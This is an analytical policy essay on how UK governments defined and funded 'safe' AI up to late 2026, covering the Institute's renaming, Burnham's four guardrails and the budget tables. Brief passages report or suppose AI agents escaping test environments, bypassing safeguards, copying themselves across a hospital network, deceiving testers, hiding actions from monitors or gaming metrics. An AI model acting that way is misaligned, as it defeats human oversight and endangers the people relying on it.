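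Later events are consistent with this view. The Institute kept its access to leading American models, expanded its alignment research, and continued joint testing with its American counterpart, which the US government had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. But we can't know whether the Institute would have fared worse under its old name. Australia called its new body an AI Safety Institute and signed a cooperation agreement with the UK in May 2026, so the word "safety" was still acceptable to at least one close ally.

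The international network changed its name too. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that ten institutes or equivalent bodies had formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was about to hold its first meeting. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Institute was using this name by February 2026, and ministers used it in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The new name describes the members' methods without specifying which harms they look for. It contains neither "safety" nor "security", so members that no longer use the same word can share it.

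### The bill that did not appear

The Institute still lacked legal powers after it was renamed. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised the AI Safety Institute's scope and powers. It argued that testing a model in isolation reveals too little about how the model will affect people in a school or a hospital, and that the AI Safety Institute could examine only what companies chose to show it. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to have a legal right of access to models and to work as part of a wider system of regulation. Labour's bill could have addressed the lack of powers, and ministers were still promising legislation in July 2025.

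The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained plans for 37 bills but no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) found no plans in the speech for further regulation of AI, although ministers had talked two years earlier about placing requirements on AI developers. The closest measure was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could try out new products, including AI.

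In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the Institute's work as "invaluable" but wrote that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The MPs found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the Institute would see new models before release, that it would learn about accidents, or that a company would act if the Institute thought a model more dangerous than the company did.

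The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps. Besides access to models, it wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a power to restrict or halt the use of a model. It also recommended a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. These proposals went much further than the requirements Sunak's ministers had considered in February 2024, and the government had not put any of them into a bill.

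In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass". According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), his reason was that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. The risk is real, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and might decide that the British market is not worth the trouble. But the voluntary system has a similar weakness, because a company can already legally withhold a new model from the Institute.

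## Human control and the return of safety in 2026

Voluntary access to models became a public issue in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years.

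Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that British officials had told AI companies they expected full visibility of new models and had threatened to legislate for it. On 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that the US government had some say in the evaluation, though officials did not explain its role. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, had said in September that Britain's "special access" to American models was partly why ministers would want to stay aligned with the United States. If he was right, the Institute's access also gives the US government some influence over British AI policy.

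### The United Nations speech

On 22 September, in his first speech to the UN General Assembly as prime minister, Burnham said AI would "multiply the threat" from Russian disinformation and cyberattacks (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*). He then said that decisions about frontier AI were "too important to be left to chance" and that elected governments had to take them.

Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" that would secure transparency and access and "ensure that AI development is safe". He applied "safe" to the way companies build AI, whereas ministers in 2018 had promised the safe use of data and AI because they thought the danger lay mostly in applications.

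In the speech, Burnham also announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. Stan (2026) noted in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham gave no further detail.

A few hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump told the same assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. He did not join a separate plan for global rules led by Norway and Finland and backed by more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada. He said the G20 effort would bring such initiatives together.

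### The ban that ministers refused

Some parliamentarians wanted the government to stop the most dangerous systems from being built. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in the UK. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement through the G20. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

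The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A British ban would have had little direct effect on the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese, and the signatories partly recognised this by asking for an international agreement. Eleven days later, Burnham took up the G20 half of their request, but he sought standards for building advanced AI rather than a ban.

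Ministers also avoided committing to any particular law. In a letter that UK Parliament published, the chair of the Commons science committee had asked whether companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" after a recent incident, and what developers were doing to stop AI systems from bypassing containment. When Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, asked about regulation, Narayan (2026) answered on 23 September that the "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people" and that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan used "safety and security" as a general promise to protect the public and did not say which AI risks he had in mind.

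### Loss of control in a cyber security bill

Earlier in the year the government had presented loss of control as a concern of experts rather than as its own. In February a parliamentarian asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology how it defined the term and whether other departments shared the definition. The minister, Narayan, replied in writing on 5 March that the possibility "is taken seriously by many experts".

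On 12 October the Cabinet Office presented loss of control as a risk that the government itself had to prepare for, and listed it among the risks from which essential services might need better protection. Ministers promised only to "explore" providing that protection through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules.

The bill is mainly about attacks on services that people depend on. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release of 30 November from the Prime Minister's Office, describes its main provisions. The bill would impose tougher rules on health, energy and water providers, extend the law to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours.

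Bringing loss of control into this regime weakens the usual distinction between safety and security, because an AI system that escapes oversight may have no hostile person behind it. Suppose an AI agent that a supplier uses to maintain a hospital's software starts copying itself across the hospital's computers and locks staff out. The hospital has to detect the agent, cut it off, restore hospital records and report what happened, much as it would if a criminal had broken in, because the effect on patients matters more to the hospital than whether anyone intended it.

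The agent's developers could have tested it for this behaviour, restricted what it could do or decided not to release it. Safety in the 2023 sense was largely about such decisions. A law that puts duties on hospitals and data centres can limit the damage, but it does not by itself hold AI developers responsible for releasing systems they cannot control. Narayan urged companies not to release such systems, but he did not announce a rule against it.

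Some of the other October measures were closer to the safety practices of industries such as aviation. Ministers wanted to find ways to identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The National Cyber Security Centre and the Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which might spread "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also promised to support AI verification, which checks developers' claims about how they have built and tested their systems. Verification is similar to the assurance that officials had encouraged since 2021, but its main purpose here was to reduce serious risks from advanced AI.

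By the end of November, the government had made no firm proposal to address loss of control in the bill. The press release of 30 November describes the bill without mentioning loss of control. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Burnham's office announced only one amendment, which would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.

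The general definition of AI safety had not changed either. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing dated 12 October (Rough, 2026), still gave the government's interpretation in the broad wording of the introduction to the 2023 summit. Ministers, however, used the word "safety" mostly for the most capable systems.

### The Commons report of 18 November

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearing evidence the day after the October announcement. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and MPs put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The Institute and senior officials appeared last. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said that companies could not have the freedom "to unleash dangers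 they cannot control".

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI agents had already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It also cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, as saying that hostile groups were interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. The paper's subtitle, "AI safety and security", covers both kinds of danger.

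The committee's idea of safety includes what happens before a product reaches the public. Besides the missing powers over access, incidents and release, it identified a lack of controls on how companies train models and use them internally. A company could lose control of a model it had never released. The MPs also wanted stronger safeguards for open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the files needed to run them and, unlike the developer of a chatbot, cannot withdraw access once people have copied those files.

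There was also no agreed definition of acceptable risk. Under the commitments made in Seoul in 2024, each company sets its own thresholds. The committee wanted government, answerable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. It proposed a framework of digital rights to protect people from more ordinary harms, and asked for evidence on a global convention in 2027.

The MPs on the committee still justified much of this by arguing, as ministers had since 2018, that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. They differed from ministers mainly in wanting to earn that trust through legal duties.

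### A hedged letter and a firm press release

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of the AI Security Institute, wrote a letter to Burnham on 29 November. The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

De Zoete and Burnikell were "highly uncertain" but believed that, if development kept to its present course, AI might outpace people's ability to supervise it and keep it in check. They warned of "potentially significant consequences for harm" but did not specify how large that harm could be.

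They also described evidence that AI was speeding up companies' development of new models, but called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. This is called recursive self-improvement, because each improved system could help to produce a better one.

The directors wrote much more firmly about the limits of existing safety methods than about when dangerous systems would arrive. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also told Burnham that current techniques had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable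 systems".

Burnham's office used stronger language about the future. In the press release he said that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The tipping point is a factual claim, and Burnham made it without the doubt the Institute had expressed. The statement about control is a principle, so it doesn't need to be qualified as a forecast would.

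Elsewhere in the same release, Burnham's office wrote more cautiously that "it looks like we could be approaching" the point at which AI develops with little or no human involvement. Burnham was also open about the Institute's uncertainty. He read the words "highly uncertain" aloud to MPs, and the government put the letter online about ten minutes after the press release.

News coverage blurred the difference a little further. The Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributes to the Institute the remark that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says this in his own words, after he has finished quoting that part of the letter.

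In the press release, "safety" was also once again the name for the whole aim. Burnham promised to put "AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda" and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The body advising him was still called the AI Security Institute. Ministers did not propose restoring its old name, though it might have suited the new policy better.

### The four guardrails

Burnham offered four principles as the start of an international conversation. The table sets out what the press release and his evidence to MPs said about which systems are covered, which harm is meant, who is protected and who has a duty.

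| Guardrail | Systems | Harm | Who needs protection | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | AI in general, with frontier models most in mind | AI that acts against people's wishes and cannot be stopped | "We", left undefined | Not stated |
| Transparency: developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Models whose developers know of dangers | Governments and the public being caught unprepared | Governments and the public | Developers |
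| Independent verification: outside experts check how developers manage risks | Developers' most advanced models | Badly managed risks and unfounded claims of safety | Not stated | Independent experts, perhaps based inside the companies |
| Public benefit: AI serves science and medicine and stays away from "bad actors" | AI in general | Misuse and loss of public confidence | The public | Developers |

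The control guardrail begins with the words "AI does what we want", but "we" could mean a company, its customers or a government, which may want different things. An AI system that helps a fraudster write convincing emails is doing what its user wants, so control alone would not make it safe for anyone else. The public benefit guardrail addresses this by adding protection from misuse.

The transparency guardrail gives developers the clearest task. A company that finds its model has deceived testers, for example, should tell the government quickly. The purpose is much the same as that of the Institute, which ministers set up in 2023 to "minimise surprise". Independent verification goes further because outsiders would not have to take the company's account on trust. Burnham told MPs that experts might be "embedded within the AI labs".

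Public benefit may be the hardest of the four to agree on. Burnham wanted developers to concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors", which is difficult to reconcile with publishing a model's files for anyone to use. The Commons committee had noted that Chinese developers were producing more open-weight models, and China is a member of the G20. Governments are also unlikely to agree on which users count as bad actors.

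None of the guardrails specifies what should happen when a developer fails a check. If humans must always keep control, a company that cannot control a model should presumably have to stop training or using it. Companies had promised something similar in Seoul, and the committee wanted a public power to restrict or halt a model. Burnham's principles would let governments learn about a dangerous system sooner but do not include that power.

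### What had been done by early December

Most of the programme was still a promise when Burnham announced it.

| Measure | Done by early December 2026 | Still promised |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Burnham proposed four guardrails | An international agreement during the 2027 G20 presidency |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Burnham announced it, with himself as chair | Decisions on benefits and risks |
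| International standards | Burnham gave the Institute the task | Details for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami |
| Testing of new models | The Institute began evaluating the latest generation | Help for other countries, and independent evaluation offered to companies |
| Loss of control in the cyber regime | Ministers agreed to explore it | Any legal duty |
| Incidents involving AI agents | Officials began planning a response | A way to report near misses |
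| AI for government cyber defence | Two pilots helped to find and fix over 1,000 possible weaknesses | A larger programme |
| Response to the DWP attack | Burnham ordered an urgent investigation | Lessons for other departments and a review of their defences |

The Cabinet committee could matter even without a new law. Ministers use such committees to settle disagreements between departments, and since July responsibility for AI safety and online safety had been split between different ministers. The prime minister chairs the committee, so it could resolve such disputes quickly. It is also tasked with unlocking AI's opportunities, so the same ministers will weigh caution against growth.

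The Institute's standards are due soonest of the international promises. They could let testers measure "control", for example by checking whether a model obeys an instruction to stop or hides what it is doing from a monitor. But the Institute cannot make a company or another government follow them. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

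The term "Compact" also left open whether Burnham wanted a treaty or a political statement like the Bletchley Declaration. He told MPs that the guardrails were a way to get countries "talking the same language", which suggests he expected to begin with a statement.

### The reasons ministers gave

Burnham's main stated reason for acting now was that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build new models. According to Faisal, the Institute wrote in its letter that OpenAI had valued the use of its research agents in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This shows that OpenAI was relying heavily on agents, but it doesn't measure how much they sped up research. It is good evidence that AI was taking part in AI research, but much weaker evidence that people would soon stop being involved in it.

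Burnham also cited cyberattacks, saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack on DWP had forced services offline, and its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. These attacks are a strong reason to improve the country's defences, but they provide little evidence about loss of control, because the AI was doing what its users wanted. The November figure also depends on how many victims report attacks and can tell that AI was involved.

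Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He told MPs that people in the companies thought intervention was needed and that "even they are becoming worried". The companies know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so their warnings deserve attention. But they also gain from being seen to have powerful technology, and established companies can often meet new rules more easily than smaller rivals.

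Byrne asked how far the companies would really accept the guardrails, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered by describing his conversations with the companies. Byrne's example shows how transparency and independent verification can fail together, because an expert may be allowed inside a company and still be unable to tell the public what they found.

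### Critics on both sides

Many of Burnham's critics wanted him to go further. At the Liberal Democrat conference in September, Davey called for a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI and a new international safety agency. A pause would apply before anyone had shown that a particular system was out of control, whereas Burnham's guardrails let development continue under scrutiny. Jones thought Britain should have signed the Norwegian and Finnish proposal, then offered to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it. He called the countries behind the proposal Britain's "natural allies".

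Burnham's preference for the G20 has a practical basis, because its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from. An agreement without those two countries would have little effect on those models. But an agreement that needs American consent may be much weaker, and countries that already agree could make progress sooner on their own.

Other objections concern the danger itself. Trump had dismissed fears about AI safety as a "hoax" and said at the UN that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Rough gives a more measured reason for doubt, which is that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Institute's letter is consistent with that uncertainty, since its directors were asking Burnham to take seriously a danger whose likelihood they could not establish and which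 they had no reliable way to prevent.

Burnham tried to make the proposal acceptable to both sides. He told MPs that AI could bring large gains in health and productivity, and that he did not want to suggest "all is doom". He also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the Institute. He said the companies themselves saw a lack of "guardrails", and added that this was President Trump's phrase.

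## What the money was spent on

When Burnham called for human control of AI on 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office wrote that the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. In 2018 ministers had announced £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which could only advise. Spending on AI safety has grown a great deal since then, but much less than those two figures suggest, because only about a quarter of the Budget money was for the AI Security Institute.

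### Sums and dates

Ministers and public funding bodies used "safe", "trustworthy", "responsible" and related words to describe what these sums were for. UKRI is UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research.

| Date | Recipient or scheme | Sum | Stated purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | £9m | Advice on "safe, ethical and innovative uses" of data technologies | Announced |
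| April 2018 | 11 university projects | £11m | Ethics and security of data sharing | Announced |
| 2020 | UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme | £33m | Machines that act with little supervision and deserve trust | Awarded |
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100m at first | British capability in safe and reliable models | Announced |
| June 2023 | UKRI's Responsible AI UK programme | £31m | A national network for research on responsible AI | Awarded |
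| February 2024 | Regulators | £10m | Skills and tools for dealing with AI | Announced |
| May 2024 | Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5m, starting with £4m | Helping society adapt to AI's risks | 20 grants awarded by April 2025 |
| Early 2025 | Challenge Fund | £5m | AI security, including human oversight | Announced |
| June 2025 | AI Security Institute | £240m over four years | Scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI | Budgeted |
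| Summer 2025 | Alignment Project | Over £15m, later £27m with partners' money | Making AI systems pursue the intended aims | 60 projects chosen by February 2026 |
| September 2025 | AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11m | New ways of checking AI systems | Announced |
| 2025–26 | Regulators' Pioneer Fund | £8.9m | "Pro-innovation regulation" of new technologies, including AI | Awarded |
| October 2026 | AI Security Institute | £120m extra, no period given | Testing, research and technical standards | Announced |
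| October 2026 | Whole Budget security package, including the £120m | About £500m | AI testing, cyber defence and public services | Announced |

Adding up the column would count some money twice, since the Institute probably paid for at least part of its grant schemes from its own budget. Few of the announcements gave the period the money covered, so most of the amounts can't be converted to an exact yearly figure.

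Almost none of these sums are for money actually spent. DSIT (2026) published its accounts for the year to March 2026 in July 2026. The table of spending by main area has separate lines for the Meteorological Office and the Geospatial Commission, but none for the Institute. The only AI item in the department's explanation of its underspending that year is £21.3 million left unspent because of a supercomputer project.

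The next accounts may be harder to follow, because the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office during the financial year. When ministers broke up DSIT, peers asked what would happen to science and technology funding during the transition. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said a reorganised department would take 12 months to settle, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly.

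### A yearly figure for the Institute

The Institute is the one body in the table with enough published detail for a proper yearly comparison. DSIT counts the £240 million as part of its research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30:

£240 million ÷ 4 = £60 million a year.

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. On these figures, ministers planned to cut its yearly budget by £6 million, or about 9%, before inflation. The two figures may not cover exactly the same costs, since the £240 million comes only from the research budget. Even so, the 2025 settlement roughly kept the Institute at its existing size, which fits DSIT's description of the money as "continued investment".

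The extra £120 million in the 2026 Budget is a real increase. The Treasury did not say how long it would last. If ministers spread it over the same four years, the Institute would have

(£240 million + £120 million) ÷ 4 = £90 million a year.

If the money were spent over the last three of those years, the Institute's yearly funding would rise from £66 million to £100 million.

The £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also had no stated period. Even if the Centre had spent it all in one year, that would be only about a seventh of what the Institute now gets annually. Part of the difference reflects the kind of work rather than how much ministers cared about it, because a small advisory committee needs much less money than a laboratory that hires machine learning researchers.

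### Computing and adoption

Most public money for AI went to other things. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that ministers set aside £2 billion in June 2025 for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, their programme for growth, and that the Institute's £240 million (12%) came out of it. DSIT committed £1 billion to computing for AI researchers, over four times the Institute's share, and up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the same review also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, though that machine will serve scientists in every field.

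The proportion was lower in 2018. The UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018) valued the AI Sector Deal at almost £1 billion, of which nearly £300 million was private, leaving roughly £700 million of public money. The Centre's £9 million and the £11 million for university projects on data ethics and security together equal about 3% of that public money. Ministers also promised £20 million for pilot projects to help service industries such as law and insurance use AI, over twice what the Centre received.

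This comparison is rough because the two packages paid for different things, but it suggests that work on AI's risks received more money, and a larger share of AI funding, in 2025 than in 2018.

The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021), published three years into the deal, lists where the 2018 money went. The largest sum is £210 million for an AI and quantum computing centre in north-west England, of which IBM provided £38 million. It is followed by doctoral training (up to £100 million), medical imaging centres (up to £100 million) and AI programmes in engineering, urban planning and healthcare (up to £79 million). The entries on ethics are nearly all guidance, for instance on explaining automated decisions and on buying AI for public services, and have no sums attached. The list does not mention the Centre. Most of the money was clearly not for making AI "safe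 and ethical", but guidance costs little to write, so low spending doesn't prove that officials neglected the subject.

The 2021 list includes three pilots of data trusts, the data-sharing arrangements that Hall and Pesenti had recommended. Officials listed them under "legal, fair, ethical and safe data sharing", and they are the closest the list comes to a practical test of "safe". The pilots addressed the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and public services in the London borough of Greenwich.

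The Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, so some of the money spent on supercomputers also pays for safety research. Nobody has published how much of the supercomputers' time the Institute uses, but other researchers presumably use most of it.

### What researchers had to study

Grant calls show what "AI safety" meant in practice better than ministers' speeches do, because researchers had to shape their projects to fit the calls.

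Under the label "trustworthy", UKRI paid for a central hub at the University of Southampton and six research groups elsewhere. The groups covered functionality, resilience, security, trust, verifiability, and governance and regulation. Much of this work was engineering, and several of the topics resemble the qualities Leslie listed in the Alan Turing Institute's 2019 guide to AI safety. Southampton also led Responsible AI UK, under the same director, the computer scientist Gopal Ramchurn. That programme gave more attention to AI's effects on people, with projects on policing, language models in medicine, and ways for members of the public to audit AI systems.

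"Systemic safety" appeared as a new field in May 2024. DIGIT, a technology news site, described it as understanding how to reduce AI risks "at a societal level" and how institutions, systems and infrastructure can adapt, and said the programme would broaden the Institute's remit. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called this a second phase, after the testing of models, and said it was about "making AI safe across the whole of society" (Computer Weekly). Applicants had to be based in the UK. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the Institute offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects. Twenty grants at the maximum would cost £4 million, the amount ministers committed to the first round.

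The Challenge Fund opened soon after the Institute became the AI Security Institute. It also offered grants of up to £200,000, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports. The UK Government wanted research on the "systemic disruptions" that could result if AI failed or was misused in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Such a project would have suited the Systemic Safety Grants equally well. The new fund also covered controls that let people "reliably monitor and intervene" when AI systems act on their own.

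The Alignment Project differed much more from earlier spending. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists information theory, cryptography, computational complexity (the study of how hard problems are to compute) and cognitive science among its research priorities. Applicants anywhere in the world could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, or occasionally more. They could also get cloud computing credits, venture capital and help from the Institute's researchers. By February 2026, with money from new partners, the fund had reached £27 million and chosen 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. That is an average of at most £450,000 per project, because the partners may have kept some money for later rounds.

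A researcher studying an AI agent that schedules operations in a hospital would ask a different question under each word.

| Word in the call | Question the researcher might ask |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Can engineers verify that the agent always follows its rules, even when the data is wrong? |
| Responsible | Do some groups of patients wait longer, and who answers for it? |
| Systemic safety | What happens if hundreds of hospitals use the same agent and it fails everywhere at once? |
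| Security | Could someone misuse the agent, and can staff step in when it acts alone? |
| Alignment | Does the agent help patients, or has it learned to make waiting-time figures look good? |

The calls would have funded different mixes of work, although a large project could ask all five questions and a good researcher could probably reword a proposal on human oversight to fit any of the calls. For example, a researcher with a new theorem about honest AI would have had little chance under "responsible", and a study of how patients feel about automated scheduling would have struggled under "alignment".

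Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the Institute should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it should concentrate on work only it can do. The Institute was already a funder when they wrote in November 2026, although the "more than £15 million" it reports in grants is less than a quarter of one year's budget. Its staff do have to design the calls for proposals and advise the recipients, but grants let mathematicians who would never join a government laboratory work on its problems.

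### Whether the word or the money came first

Ministers did each of these at least once: adopted a term and then found money for it, decided on the money and then looked for a term to describe it, and changed the term while the same people carried on with the same work.

Assurance is the best example of a term that appeared in government documents before it received funding. CDEI published its roadmap in December 2021, and ministers announced the £11 million innovation fund in September 2025. The gap of nearly four years makes it hard to argue that the term alone led to the funding. By 2025, an assurance industry existed that could use the money and ask for more. The passage on general intelligence in the 2021 National AI Strategy had even less effect on spending, since ministers gave the promised work on catastrophic risk no budget of its own.

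Ministers announced £100 million for the Taskforce in April 2023 to build British capability. By September, Hogarth was using the money to hire people who could test AI for dangerous abilities. The Taskforce's name and most of its purpose changed after ministers had announced the money. The longer-term commitment followed in November 2023, when Sunak promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to invest in the safe development of AI for the rest of the decade.

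The Institute's work mostly continued, including its grants, after ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025. It had invited applications for Systemic Safety Grants in October 2024, and it announced the 20 winners on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. Four months after the renaming, it received a settlement worth about the same per year as before. If ministers had hoped the new name would persuade the Treasury to pay more, it didn't that year, though the Institute might have received less under the old one.

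The new word may have had more effect on the Alan Turing Institute, which had published Leslie's guide. In July 2025 the technology secretary proposed that the institute shift its focus to "national security, defence and sovereign capability". Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records a question that October about whether a new cyber-defence programme would affect funding for the institute's other AI research. Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that the reforms would build on the institute's existing strengths. Such a shift could move more research money than any of the small grant schemes, but the proposal does not show what the institute spent.

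Announcement dates can also be a poor guide to when ministers agreed spending. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. On 28 October John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, announced £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to do much the same thing. Departments negotiate Budgets for weeks or months beforehand, so ministers had probably agreed the money, or nearly agreed it, by the first announcement.

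### Inside the £500 million

Healey's plans came out in stages. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed most of the security money on 24 October, four days before the Budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported two additions on Budget day, the unit for AI agents and £24 million for cyber security in public services. Burnham's office counted the package again on 30 November, so adding up the three announcements would count some of the money three times.

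| Item | Sum | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Risks from advanced AI models |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | AI agents operating outside their intended controls |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Biological threats, whether or not AI helped to create them |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Weak points in infrastructure that any attacker could use |
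| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyberattacks of all kinds |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Cyberattacks of all kinds |
| Total | £479m | |

Burnham's office did not itemise its £500 million, but these items add up to £479 million, which is close enough to suggest that they are the main parts. The office's description leaves out biosecurity, the largest item, without which the total would be only £314 million.

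The Institute's £120 million is 25% of the £479 million, and adding the unit for AI agents brings the share to 33%. These two items are the closest to what ministers meant by AI safety in 2023, which was protection from what AI systems might do or help people to do. Much of the rest pays for AI as a means of protection. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, including natural ones, and another £65 million of that initiative is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. The vulnerability centre will use AI to find flaws in important computer systems. Fixing a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, would help protect patients even from criminals who don't use AI.

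The National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are neither cash nor public money.

Ministers had practical reasons for grouping all this together. Attackers were already using AI, and knowing what the newest models can do helps defenders decide what to fix first. HM Treasury also argued that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and public services could withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats. Separating cyber defence against AI from cyber defence in general would require some arbitrary choices.

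But the grouping makes spending on AI safety very hard to measure, because the total depends on what the person counting means by "safety". The EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the Treasury's list of 24 October and found that security accounted for £415 million of £621 million. Koopman gave a combined figure of more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". Someone counting only tests of frontier models and research on them would start from £120 million. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs. It left this out of its "AI Security" list, although the first full International AI Safety Report had covered effects on jobs.

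The comparison with earlier spending has the same problem. Burnham's office said the £500 million was "on top of £200m at the last Spending Review", but did not say what the £200 million was for. It matches neither the £240 million for the Institute nor the £210 million for DSIT's January 2026 plan for the government's own cyber security. If ministers later moved £50 million from testing AI models to the National Cyber Shield, the headline total would stay the same, and accounts laid out like DSIT's would not show the change.

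## Why the words changed

Spending does not explain why ministers kept changing what they meant by "safe" AI, because funding sometimes came before a new term and sometimes after it. The five main explanations are that the technology advanced; that experts and companies supplied ready-made definitions; that a new prime minister or party took over; that ministers wanted standing abroad, especially with the United States; and that ministers wanted economic growth all along and chose words to suit it. Each explanation implies something about when the words should have changed, and to what.

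| Change | Prime minister's time in office | Recent technology | Wording already available | Events abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017: "safe and ethical" use | May, 16 months | Steady progress, no single shock | Calls for a data ethics body | Britain preparing to leave the EU |
| September 2021: trustworthiness backed by evidence | Johnson, 26 months | Steady progress, no single shock | OECD principles of 2019, which Britain helped to develop | EU proposal for an AI Act |
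| April to September 2023: dangers at the frontier | Sunak, 6 to 11 months | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The July paper on frontier AI | Plans for a British summit |
| February 2025: "security" | Starmer, 7 months | OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's new model | The language of the security agencies | Trump's return, the Paris summit |
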